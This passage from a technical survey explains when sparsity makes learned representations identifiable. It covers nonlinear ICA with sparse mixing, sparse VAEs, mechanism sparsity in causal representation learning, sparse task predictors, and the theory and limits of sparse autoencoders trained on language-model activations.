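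The condition is equivalent to a simpler one, that no source may affect every observation that another source affects. If source 2 affects everything that source 1 affects, no choice of observations can isolate source 1 from source 2. If instead every other source misses at least one observation that source 1 affects, we can choose one such observation for each of them, and source 1 is the only source that affects all the chosen observations.

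Zheng and colleagues' theorem also requires that f and its inverse are smooth, that the sources are independent, and that the Jacobian varies enough across source values. If the estimated function reproduces the data and its Jacobian has no more connections than that of f, each estimated component is an invertible function of one source. A method may therefore return the cube of a source, for example, but no component mixes two sources.

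Structural sparsity is not enough by itself to identify the sources. The cyclic example satisfies it, yet two linear mixtures gave the same covariance. The nonlinear theorem does not cover this example because a linear map has the same Jacobian everywhere. Zheng and colleagues' separate result for linear mixtures of Gaussian sources excludes the example by adding a condition that links the estimated matrix to the true one.

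#### From the theorem to an estimator

Zheng and colleagues train an invertible network to maximise the likelihood minus an L1 penalty. The theorem counts connections in the Jacobian of the mixing function, but their penalty applies to the Jacobian of its inverse, which maps observations to sources. The two Jacobians can differ greatly in sparsity. For example, the cyclic matrix has three zeros, but its inverse has none. Zheng and Zhang later penalised the mixing Jacobian itself in experiments with an auxiliary variable, but kept the earlier objective for experiments without one.

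In simulations, the estimated sources correlated more strongly with the true ones for data that met the conditions than for baseline data that did not. As the number of sources grew, accuracy fell on the baseline data but stayed stable on the data that met the conditions. However, the sparse data sets also had other helpful properties that the baseline lacked, including a simpler Jacobian determinant, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sparsity.

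#### How often the condition holds

Zheng and Zhang extended the theorem to data with more observations than sources, where its condition, structural sparsity, is easier to meet. They generated 50 random patterns of connections for each of several sizes, with each connection present with probability one half. Few patterns met the condition when there were as many observations as sources, but almost all did when there were many more observations.

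A short calculation explains the trend. The chance that one given source's observations all lie inside another's is (3/4)ᵐ for m observations. Ten sources form 90 ordered pairs, so the expected number of violations is 90 × (3/4)ᵐ:

| Observations | Expected violations among 10 sources |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 0.0009 |

Zheng and Zhang conclude that the condition very likely holds for photographs, which may have millions of pixels and only a dozen hidden concepts. But the calculation assumes that connections are independent, which isn't true of those between a scene and its pixels.

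### Sparse decoders and anchor features

Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, build sparse connections into a VAE. Their sparse VAE gives each observed feature j its own vector of weights wⱼ, one weight per factor. To generate that feature, the model multiplies the factors z by these weights, passes the result through a neural network shared by all features, and adds noise:

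xⱼ = f(wⱼ ⊙ z)ⱼ + noise,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If a weight is zero, the factor cannot affect the feature. A prior pushes most weights close to zero while leaving the others free to be large.

The identifiability result relies on anchor features, each of which depends on only one factor. A word that occurs only in articles about sport would be an anchor for a sports factor. Every factor needs at least two anchors that depend on it through the same function, but the anchors need not be known in advance. Unlike in ICA, the factors may be correlated.

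The proof requires two anchors per factor because it uses the covariance matrix to find them. Suppose two factors have variance one and correlation 0.6, and each anchor equals its factor plus independent noise. Two anchors for the same factor then have a covariance of 1, while anchors for different factors have a covariance of 0.6. A feature that averages the two factors has a covariance of 0.8 with any anchor. The largest covariances therefore show which anchors share a factor, and once we know the anchors, each factor is determined up to an invertible function of itself.

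The argument needs two further assumptions. The covariance between two factors must be smaller than the variance of either, which fails if every article about sport is also about politics. Features that are not anchors must not respond too strongly to the factors. For example, a feature equal to three times the first factor plus the second would have a covariance of 3.6 with the first factor's anchors, which is more than those anchors have with each other.

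The training algorithm relies on the sparsity prior instead of searching the covariance matrix for anchors, and Moran and colleagues do not prove that training reaches the right solution. Training also takes a lot of computation, because each step needs a separate pass through the network for every feature.

#### What the sparse VAE recovered

In one simulation, two factors with correlation 0.6 generated the seven features z₁, 2z₁, 3z₁², 4z₂, 5z₂, 6 sin(z₂) and 7z₁z₂, plus noise. The sparse VAE started with five factors, switched off three and recovered the true pattern, while a standard VAE recovered only the second factor fairly well. No two of these functions are identical, so the method can evidently succeed even when the data do not strictly meet the theorem's anchor condition.

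Moran and colleagues repeated this test with correlations from 0 to 0.8, using 25 data sets at each level. The sparse VAE matched the true factors better than the standard VAE at every level, though its scores declined above 0.4. Variational sparse coding, which makes the factors' activity sparse instead of their connections, did worse than both. Moran and colleagues attribute this to the factors always being active in these data.

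They also tested the methods on ratings of 300 films (MovieLens), word counts from about 10,000 scientific abstracts (PeerRead), and the activity of 558 genes in 3,005 cells from the mouse cortex. The first two columns show the negative log-likelihood of held-out data, where lower is better. The third shows how accurately a classifier predicted a cell's type from the factors.

| Method | MovieLens | PeerRead | Cell type |
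|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse VAE | 170.9 | 245.0 | 95% |
| Standard VAE | 175.9 | 252.6 | 94% |
| Variational sparse coding | 192.2 | 252.9 | 89% |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 198.6 | 267.2 | 91% |
| OI-VAE | 212.1 | 260.6 | 80% |

OI-VAE also uses sparse connections, but with a different penalty, so sparse connections alone do not explain the sparse VAE's results.

These figures are weak evidence about identification. The classifier takes weighted sums of the factors, so mixing them with any invertible matrix would not change its best possible accuracy. The film factors provide some direct evidence. One grouped *Alien*, *Gattaca* and *The Fifth Element*, and another animated children's films. But non-negative matrix factorisation also found interpretable topics, even though it predicted held-out data less well.

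### The dependence on observed coordinates

Whether the connections are sparse depends on which quantities are recorded. If two sources each reach a different microphone, there are two connections. If an engineer stores only the sum and difference of the recordings, there are four, although no information is lost. Comon's theorem holds for both versions of the data, but methods based on sparse connections can fail on the second. Running PCA before such a method may therefore destroy the sparsity it relies on.

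Genes, words and films suit these methods because each column of the data has the same meaning in every sample. Moran and colleagues state that their model does not suit images, because a given pixel shows different things in different photographs. Structural sparsity has this problem too, because an object counts as connected to a pixel if its position affects that pixel in at least one arrangement of the scene. If two objects can each appear anywhere in the frame, both are connected to every pixel, so adding pixels does not help.

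Zheng and colleagues nevertheless report success on Triangles, a dataset of synthetic images defined by a triangle's rotation, width, height and grey level. The network's four main components appeared to match these factors. But structural sparsity cannot hold if those factors are the sources, because grey level affects every pixel that width affects. Any pixel that changes with width must lie inside the triangle at some settings, and there it also changes with grey level. Something other than the theorem must explain the result, perhaps the design of the network.

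Zheng and Zhang obtained similar pictures from 240,000 images of handwritten digits, with components that seemed to control line thickness, slant, upper width and height. Nobody knows the true sources of these images, and the researchers judged the match by eye.

Gene expression can violate the condition too. The total amount of RNA captured from a cell affects the measured activity of every gene, including all the genes involved in any biological process. Unless analysts remove this factor first, no gene is an anchor for any other factor, and structural sparsity fails for all the other factors. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with microphones crowded together in a safari park, where the sound of almost every animal reaches every microphone.

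Weaker conditions cover some of these cases. For linear mixing, Ng and colleagues allow one source's support to lie inside another's if the two differ in at least two positions, as in the three-source example with irregular weights. For nonlinear mixing, Zheng and Zhang allow some sources to have dense connections and to depend on one another if their distribution changes with an auxiliary variable. The remaining sources must be independent, keep the same distribution as that variable changes, and satisfy structural sparsity among themselves. With d dense sources, the theorem requires d + 1 suitable values of the auxiliary variable. For a single dense source such as captured RNA, two laboratory batches could be enough if the biological processes have the same distribution in both.

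## Sparse changes and sparse tasks in causal representation learning

Causal representation learning is the problem of recovering the hidden factors behind raw observations such as images, and the causal relations between those factors. The usual model of an observation is x = f(z), where z holds the factors and f is an unknown invertible function, so, as in nonlinear ICA, independence alone does not determine z.

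Sparse connections between factors and pixels do not help identify the factors when objects can move around the whole frame. But each object may still interact with only a few others, and answering any one question about the scene may require only a few factors.

### Sparse influences between factors

Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, use the sparsity of influences over time. In their example, a camera films a tree, a robot and a ball while an operator steers the robot by remote control. The learner receives the images and the commands, but not the horizontal positions of the three objects. Each position depends on its own previous value and perhaps on a few other things:

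| Position now | Tree before | Robot before | Ball before | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | yes | no | no | no |
| Robot | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ball | yes | yes | yes | no |

A model could replace the positions of the robot and the ball with their sum and difference and still produce the same images. But a command that affected only one position would then affect both new factors, so one connection would become two. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore learn the factors and the graph of influences together and favour graphs with few connections. They call this mechanism sparsity.

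Their theorem assumes that factors do not influence one another within a time step and that the strength of the influences varies enough. Under these assumptions, if the learned model reproduces the distribution of the observations exactly and has no more connections than the true model, its graph is the true graph with the factors relabelled.

Knowing the graph is not always enough to separate the factors. The learner recovers all of them if, for every factor i and every other factor j, at least one of the following holds:

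- A factor at the next step depends on i but not on j.
- A factor at the previous step influences i but not j.
- An action affects i but not j.

Under this criterion, no factor may share all the connections of another. This resembles structural sparsity, under which no source could affect every observation that another source affects. *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) states the criterion in an equivalent form.

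The scene with the tree, robot and ball passes even without the commands. The tree's next position depends only on its previous position. The robot's previous position influences its own next position but not the tree's, and its next position does not depend on the ball. The ball's previous position influences only its own next position. In general, a graph passes if every factor influences its own future and influence between any two factors runs in at most one direction.

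If the robot chases the ball, the ball's previous position also influences the robot, so the two have the same causes and effects apart from the commands. Without the commands, the theorem guarantees a coordinate for the tree, but the other two positions may remain mixed. With the commands, it also guarantees a coordinate that depends on the robot alone, though the ball's coordinate may still include the robot's position. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien point out a less harmful kind of mixing. A learner can typically separate an object's position from those of other objects without finding the axes used to record it.

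Actions alone can satisfy the criterion, even if earlier factors don't influence later ones. For example, three actions are enough for three factors if each action affects a different pair of factors.

### When the sparsest graph is wrong

Suppose that two factors evolve as

z₁(t) = 0.5z₁(t−1) + 0.3z₂(t−1) + noise
z₂(t) = 0.3z₁(t−1) + 0.5z₂(t−1) + noise,

where the two noise terms are independent Gaussians of equal variance. The sum of the factors is then 0.8 times its previous value plus noise, and their difference is 0.2 times its previous value plus noise. The two new noise terms are also independent. The sum and difference therefore need only two connections where the true factors need four, and minimising the number of connections selects the wrong factors.

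Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, give a general version of this example. The theorem excludes it because a linear influence has the same strength in every state, and the theorem requires strengths to vary. The 2026 paper also drops an earlier assumption about the form of the factors' distribution and, as a result, recovers each factor only up to an invertible function. Without actions, the more general theorem requires the factors to depend on more than the previous time step.

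*Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning* (2026) describes sparse influences between factors as very uncommon in dynamical systems, because each equation usually involves almost every variable. In the standard predator–prey equations, each population affects the growth of both, so the two factors have identical connections. The paper therefore relies on interventions and tells the model which factor each one targeted. This makes the graph of actions very sparse, but it requires the targets to be known.

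Other papers relax different parts of the theory. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) allows the graph to change with the state of the system. For example, a robot could influence a ball only when the two touch. The paper's method also learns the auxiliary variables instead of requiring them to be observed, and the paper proves that mechanism sparsity can recover a system's parameters from raw trajectories in some settings. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) combines changes in the factors' distributions with sparse connections to the observations, so that each can compensate for gaps in the other.

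### Training with a learned graph

To apply the theorem, Lachapelle and colleagues train a variational autoencoder in which a separate network predicts each factor from past factors and actions. A binary mask determines which of these inputs each network receives. Gradient descent cannot adjust a yes-or-no choice directly, so the model switches each mask entry on at random and learns the probability. The 2021 version penalises the expected number of active entries. The 2026 version instead limits that number and gradually lowers the limit over the first half of training, which gives the networks time to adjust.

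Counting connections also avoids the scale problem of L1 penalties, such as the penalty on connection weights in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026).

The experiments used synthetic data with 10 factors and 20 measurements, mixed by a random neural network. Lachapelle and colleagues scored each model by its mean correlation coefficient (MCC). This measure pairs each true factor with a different learned coordinate, choosing the best pairing, and averages the absolute correlations. An untrained encoder scored 0.37. The comparison includes iVAE, which uses the actions but does not learn a sparse graph:

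| Data with actions | Sparse graph | Same model without sparsity | iVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influences vary enough | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Influences vary too little | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

All of these models captured most of the information about the factors. Linear regression on all the learned coordinates together predicted the true factors with an average correlation of at least 0.93 in every case. The models without sparsity failed mainly because their individual coordinates did not match individual factors.

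The sparse models in the table had an advantage because the researchers set the limit on connections to the true number. In related tests, a selection rule that did not use the true factors chose a reasonable limit, though not always the best one. Sparsity brought no improvement on data with influences over time, no actions and too little variation in the influences.

The 2026 paper also cites work on single-cell biology in which models with sparse mechanisms adapted faster to new interventions. This is evidence that such models are useful, but it does not establish that they recover the true factors.

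### Sparse changes between observations

Mechanism sparsity allows every factor to change at every step. Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, instead assume that most changes are small and a few are large. To check this, they measured how the position and size of objects changed across more than 300,000 frame-to-frame transitions in YouTube and driving videos. The distributions of these changes had sharp peaks at zero and heavy tails.

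They model the probability of a change Δ in one factor as proportional to exp(−λ|Δ|^α), where a smaller α means sparser changes. Setting λ to 1, the exponent charges the following costs for a change in a single factor, before and after a rotation of the axes by 45 degrees:

| α | Cost of (1, 0) | Cost of (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Gaussian) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (Laplace) | 1 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 (best fit to the videos) | 1 | 1.68 |

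This is the same argument as for the L1 penalty, but applied to changes in the factors instead of their activities, so the factors can be Gaussian and active all the time.

Klindt and colleagues' theorem assumes that the factors are independent Gaussians at any one moment and that their changes are independent, with α below 2. It also assumes that the learner knows α and λ. A model that reproduces the distribution of consecutive image pairs then recovers the factors up to order and sign, even though f is nonlinear. Any map from the learned factors to the true ones must preserve both the Gaussian distribution and the distribution of changes. A rotation would preserve the Gaussian distribution, but it would alter the distribution of changes by turning jumps along one axis into diagonal jumps.

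The video measurements support the sparsity assumption better than the independence assumption. Klindt and colleagues found complex dependencies between the changes, because motion typically affects both an object's position and its apparent size. If two factors often jump together, a sparse prior may assign higher probability to a representation with a coordinate for the joint jump, just as the L1 penalty was lower with a merged atom for two features that usually occur together.

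*Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2022) studies pairs of observations that differ in only a few factors. If the mixing were linear, x = Az, the problem would reduce to dictionary learning, because the difference between the two observations, x′ − x = A(z′ − z), would be a sparse combination of the columns of A. Perturbing one factor at a time would reveal each column directly, while perturbing several at once would require varied combinations. Locatello and colleagues used a similar condition for pairs of images in 2020, requiring that, for every factor, two randomly chosen sets of changed factors have a positive probability of sharing only that factor.

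### Ordinary training determines a representation up to a matrix

A network trained on labels can also narrow down the possible representations without any sparsity. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider networks that compute the probability of an answer y given an input x as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where f(x) is the network's representation of the input, g(y) is a vector for each possible answer, and the sum runs over all the answers y′. Standard classifiers have this form, as do many language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, for which y is the next token.

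Suppose two such networks always give the same probabilities. For any two answers a and b, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)), so this number must be the same in both networks. If f has M dimensions, M pairs of answers give M linear equations. If the M difference vectors g(a) − g(b) are linearly independent in each network, solving these equations shows that the two representations are linearly equivalent, meaning that they differ only by an invertible matrix.

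The condition requires at least M + 1 possible answers, so a classifier with 512 features needs at least 513 classes. A language model usually has far more tokens than dimensions. Real networks trained separately do not give identical probabilities, so the theorem holds for them only approximately. Roeder and colleagues found that representations came closer to linear equivalence with more data, larger networks and longer training.

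Two networks can agree in this way without representing the true factors. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves that the best encoders for a supervised task are linear in the true factors if the representation has at least as many dimensions as there are factors. With fewer dimensions, the best encoders are generally nonlinear. Even when an encoder is linear, each coordinate may mix many factors, and separating them requires a further constraint such as sparsity. Researchers also use linear equivalence to justify applying sparse autoencoders to trained networks.

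### Tasks that each use a few factors

Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, obtain the further constraint from the tasks. Let f be a vector of true factors and W the weights of a linear predictor for one task. If a network learns Lf instead of f, for some invertible matrix L, the predictor can compensate, because

Wf = (WL⁻¹)(Lf).

The predictions from f and Lf are identical, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer f, even with unlimited data. But the weights on Lf may be less sparse. If a task depends only on the first of two factors, W is (1, 0). After a rotation of 45 degrees, the weights become (0.71, 0.71), so the predictor must use both coordinates.

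With limited data, this difference affects accuracy. Lachapelle and colleagues simulated 100 correlated factors, of which a task used only 5, and fitted linear predictors with an L1 penalty. With 25 training examples, predictors fitted to the true factors explained more than half of the variance in new data, while those fitted to rotated factors explained almost none. With rotated factors, the predictors needed about 150 examples to match the accuracy reached with 50 examples of the true factors. With a penalty on squared weights, which a rotation does not change, the two kinds of predictor were equally accurate.

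One task is not enough to determine the factors. A task with weights (1, 1) would have weights (0, 1.41) after the same rotation, so sparsity would favour the wrong axes. The method therefore trains one shared representation on many tasks, with a separate sparse predictor for each.

#### The theorem

The optimisation has two levels. The inner level holds the representation fixed and finds the best predictor for each task that uses no more features than the task's true predictor. The outer level chooses the representation for which these predictors have the lowest average loss. Lachapelle and colleagues show in Theorem 3.1 that every optimal representation is disentangled, with each coordinate equal to one true factor up to scale.

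The most important assumptions concern the variety of the tasks:

- The tasks' weight vectors together span all the dimensions of the representation. With some weaker conditions, this already gives linear equivalence.
- Among tasks that use the same factors, the weights vary so much that no fixed linear combination of them is zero with positive probability.
- For every factor j, the tasks that do not use j together use all the other factors. Equivalently, for any two factors, some task uses the first but not the second.

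The proof starts from the fact that varied weights almost never cancel, so if a true factor depends on a learned coordinate, almost every task that uses the factor must give that coordinate a nonzero weight. Since L is invertible, we can pair each factor with a different coordinate on which it depends. Every task then uses at least as many coordinates as factors, and the limit allows no more. The coordinate paired with factor j therefore has zero weight in every task that does not use j. Those tasks together use all the other factors, so none of them can depend on that coordinate.

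Unlike ICA, the theorem allows the factors to depend on one another. It also allows every factor to be active in every observation, so the representation can be dense while the predictors are sparse. Because the labels come from outside the images, they can connect the factors to human concepts. If people choose tasks that each depend on a few factors they can name, the theorem implies that the learned representation will recover those factors. If each task instead depended on a few of some other set of combinations of the factors, the representation would recover those combinations.

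#### How many tasks are necessary?

The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks, and Lachapelle and colleagues show what can go wrong with three. In their counterexample, each learned feature mixes all three true factors, yet every task still needs only two features:

| True weights | Weights on the mixed features |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 2) |
| (1, 0, 1) | (4, 2, 0) |
| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 4, 4) |

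Results on dictionary learning suggest that a finite number of tasks can be enough. Once the representation is linearly equivalent to the true factors, each task's weights on the learned features are a sparse combination of the rows of one unknown invertible matrix. The tasks therefore correspond to observations, and the matrix to a complete dictionary. By Cohen and Gillis's bound, twelve tasks would rule out every mixture in the three-factor case if four tasks used each pair of factors and no two tasks had proportional weights. This assumes that each task has enough data to determine its weights exactly.

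The theorem also assumes that the learner knows how many factors each task uses. A second version requires only that the average number of features used per task does not exceed the true average. In practice, Lachapelle and colleagues normalise the features to fix their scale and use an L1-type penalty, which requires neither number but must have a suitable strength. Accuracy on held-out data is not enough to choose that strength, because a representation that mixes the factors can predict just as well.

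### Experiments with sparse tasks

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the method on 3D Shapes, the synthetic images that Nelson and colleagues used to test ICA. The images vary in six factors, including the colour, size and shape of an object. Each task had 50 images, with labels equal to a weighted sum of the factors plus noise. Each factor had a 50% chance of being used in each task, and the researchers generated new tasks throughout training.

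With uncorrelated factors, the best sparse model reached an MCC of 0.99, while a model without any penalty scored 0.63. When the correlation between factors was 0.9, the sparse model still scored 0.96, and the best model with a penalty on squared weights scored 0.79. Applying ICA to the non-sparse representation worked much worse when correlations were strong, as expected, since ICA assumes independence. Except under very strong penalties, all the methods found representations linearly equivalent to the true factors, so the sparse predictors improved the choice of axes.

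The researchers also tested the method when the assumption about varied tasks did not hold. When every task used all six factors, the sparse method did poorly, and worse than the penalty on squared weights. When the factors came in three fixed pairs that always appeared together, the MCC remained reasonably high. But a random rotation of two uncorrelated factors gives an average MCC of about 0.90, so the high score does not show that the method separated the factors within each pair. In another test, all the weights were nonzero but many were small, and performance barely changed.

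These labels were simulated to fit the theorem's linear model. For a more realistic test, Lachapelle and colleagues used *mini*ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and trained a network to distinguish five classes from five examples of each. The network had about 16,000 features. A sparsity level of around 30% in the predictors did not reduce accuracy on new tasks, but accuracy fell gradually at higher levels. The true factors behind the photographs are unknown, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether the features are disentangled. The theorem also does not directly cover this version of the method, which evaluates each predictor on different examples from those used to fit it.

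Lachapelle and colleagues left nonlinear predictors to future work. *CausalWAM* (2026) proves a related result for an agent whose actions can depend nonlinearly on the factors describing the state of its environment. If the learned model has no more dependencies than the true one, and further conditions hold, it recovers which factors drive which parts of an action, up to relabelling. The pattern of dependencies contains less information than the factors themselves, because two factors that drive the same parts of an action have identical patterns. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) studies sequences in which different tasks are active at different times. It identifies when each task is active, then aims to separate the factors relevant to that task from the rest.

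## Sparsity after training: sparse autoencoders on network activations

Sparse mechanisms and sparse task predictors shape a representation during training. Researchers who want to understand an existing language model usually leave its weights unchanged and look for sparse structure in its activations. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that reconstructs each activation vector from a few atoms of a large dictionary. The model is again x = As, where x holds the activations of one layer.

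### One pass instead of a search

An SAE computes a code z from the activations x and then rebuilds x from the code:

z = σ(Wx + b)
x̂ = Dz + b′

The columns of D are the atoms. In the standard design, σ is the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

In a TopK SAE, σ keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. This avoids shrinking the entries that stay active, as an L1 penalty does. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 40 of them active at a time, on the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model.

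Classical sparse coding searches for the best code for each observation. During the search, similar atoms can account for the same part of the observation, so increasing the coefficient of one tends to reduce the coefficients of the others. An SAE mostly lacks this interaction. Its encoder computes each entry of the code from one dot product with x and a bias, and a TopK SAE also compares the entries with each other. This takes a single pass through the encoder instead of a search, which makes it practical to train SAEs on billions of activation vectors.

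SAE codes are also usually nonnegative, while the classical theorems allow either sign. A nonnegative code needs two atoms pointing in opposite directions to represent a feature that takes both signs. According to Nelson and colleagues, trained SAEs often contain such pairs.

### The three-step argument

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, give a general argument for why sparse coding should work on trained networks:

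1. A network trained to classify its inputs represents the factors behind them up to a linear map.
2. If few factors are active at once, sparse coding can undo that map, even if there are more factors than dimensions.
3. Nobody knows the true factors behind real data, so tests of interpretability check the result.

The claim about linearity rests on a 2024 theorem by Reizinger and colleagues. The map from factors to representation is linear if a continuous encoder and a linear classifier together reach the lowest possible cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. Unlike Roeder and colleagues' theorem, which relates two networks to each other, this one relates a network to the true factors, so it needs assumptions about how the data arose. The factors must lie in clusters on a sphere, and the representation must have as many dimensions as there are factors.

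In superposition there are more factors than dimensions, so the theorem does not cover the case where sparse coding is needed. The 2025 preprint of the argument, *From superposition to sparse codes*, acknowledges this gap. Zhou and Klindt's later finding makes it more serious: the best encoders are generally nonlinear when there are too few dimensions.

The evidence for linearity in superposition is experimental. The preprint compares a vision network's representations of pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together. The first two representations roughly add up to the third, and ten further examples supported this. Pure addition would lose information, since a blue triangle with a red square would have the same representation as a red triangle with a blue square.

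Compressed sensing has a proof that sparse factors can be recovered from a linear mixture when the mixing matrix is known. If the matrix is unknown, the argument also needs a uniqueness theorem for dictionaries, and the data must meet that theorem's conditions. Neither result implies that an SAE will find the right code.

The interpretability step assumes that a true factor is always easier to interpret than a mixture of several. In one test of interpretability, people look for the odd word in a set such as "one, two, three, elephant". When Murphy and colleagues replaced dense word vectors with sparse nonnegative ones in 2012, precision on an interpretability task rose from 46% to 92%. But the right answer can depend on context. In "apple, orange, android", the odd word is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if the topic is operating systems.

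### Reading features with a linear map

Even if a network stores its features linearly, a linear map may not recover them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how many dimensions a layer needs so that one dot product per feature gives that feature's strength to within ε, for every code with at most k of m features active. They prove that the number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(m/k), and that a constant times k² log m is enough. A nonlinear search for the code needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions.

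The square comes from interference. If feature j has strength zⱼ and direction aⱼ, a probe bᵢ that reads feature i returns

Σⱼ zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ),

so every other active feature adds an error. In the worst case the errors all have the same sign, and each overlap bᵢ · aⱼ must then stay below about ε/k. Among m random directions in d dimensions, the largest overlaps are around √(log m / d). Setting this equal to ε/k gives a d proportional to k² log m, and the lower bound shows that no choice of directions and probes does much better.

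Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, compare how many dimensions a search and a linear readout need for a million features with 100 active. Ignoring constants, a search needs about 920 and a linear readout about 20,000, while a typical language model has 4,096.

Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function to each probe barely helps, and the encoder of a ReLU SAE consists of such probes. However, the bound concerns the worst possible code. If the directions are random and 100 features are active with strength 1, the errors mostly cancel, and in 4,096 dimensions their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.16. A threshold of 0.7 would then miss about 3 of the 100 active features and wrongly switch on about 4 of the million others. Features of varying strength are harder to read, because the same threshold would miss about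 90% of those with strength 0.5.

### Good reconstruction without recovery

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE can return the wrong code even if its dictionary atoms are the true feature directions. The SAE they analyse has no biases or L1 penalty, and its encoder is the transpose of its dictionary.

In their example of feature shrinking, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 and directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The activations are (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). This code gives the strongest feature a lower value than the weakest and omits the feature with strength 0.8. The reconstruction is still perfect because the estimates for the two opposed features are both 0.8 too low, so the errors cancel. No other method could do better from these activations alone, because the true strengths and the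 SAE's code both produce them.

In the example of feature vanishing, the three directions are 120 degrees apart and the strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0). Part of this loss is again unavoidable, because adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activations unchanged. But the code (0.4, 0.2, 0) rebuilds the activations exactly, and a search would find it. The squared error of the SAE's reconstruction is a quarter of the activations' squared length.

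Neither problem arises when only one feature is active. Cui and colleagues prove that an SAE with the true atoms is optimal as the features become extremely sparse, if no two directions have a positive dot product. They also state that this solution is unique if the SAE has as many atoms as features.

A plain ReLU SAE does not always have a unique solution. Suppose four features have the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the SAE's four atoms are these directions rotated together by any angle. In each pair of opposite atoms, one captures the positive values along their shared axis and the other the negative values. The four atoms therefore rebuild every activation exactly, with zero loss at every angle, so ReLU alone does not select the true axes. If the features appear one at a time, they give the same four points as the earlier example of L1 and rotation, so an L1 penalty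 would select the true axes, as would a limit of one active atom.

Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that mix several features, where errors can cancel. In their experiments, this made the SAE's features more interpretable.

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to SAEs with separate encoders and decoders and to related methods. They assume that features are so rare that the loss is close to the sum of the losses from each feature appearing alone. Under this assumption, an SAE with more atoms than there are features can reach zero loss without recovering any of the true directions.

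Training can also stop at a worse solution. In the smallest example from Tang and colleagues, two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE unit responds to both and rebuilds each as (0.5, 0.5), while the other unit never responds. Small changes to the encoder alone or the decoder alone do not lower the loss. Practitioners often restart such "dead" units during training. When Tang and colleagues did this for an SAE with 131,072 units on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, the final loss was lower.

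They also built a benchmark with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, each active about 1% of the time, and trained SAEs with 16,000 atoms. A feature counted as recovered if an encoder direction had a similarity to it above 0.95. A TopK SAE recovered 85% of the features, while a ReLU SAE recovered none. The ReLU SAE's closest match to each feature had an average similarity of 0.21, compared with about 0.15 expected from 16,000 random directions. Tying some atoms to known feature directions raised the TopK SAE's recovery of the remaining features to 88%.

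#### An algorithm with a guarantee

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, found that an SAE unit reliably learns a single feature if the unit is active about as often as the feature occurs. They call this neuron resonance. Their algorithm therefore adjusts each unit's bias during training to control how often the unit is active, which also keeps units from going dead.

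Chen and colleagues proved that the algorithm recovers every feature, even when there are more features than dimensions, if the activations are sparse, nonnegative combinations of fixed directions and meet some further conditions. The proof shows that gradient training can find the right dictionary for such data, but it doesn't establish that a language model's activations meet these conditions. They also tested an extended version on language models with up to 2 billion parameters, where it learned more consistent features than the methods they compared it with.

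### Agreement between training runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the atoms of two SAEs to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once the decoder weights. They counted an atom as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

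TopK SAEs with about 32,000 atoms on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their atoms across training runs. SAEs with about 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of atoms appeared in only one. Some of these atoms had clear explanations, so a single run misses features that people can interpret.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, they report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched atoms of TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding because average similarity doesn't determine how many atoms count as shared. If half the pairs had a similarity of 0.97 and half 0.63, the average would be 0.80, but at most half the atoms would count as shared. Paulo and Belrose did find one group of pairs with high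 similarity and another with low. They also count an atom as shared only if the encoders agree, whereas Song and colleagues compare only the dictionaries.

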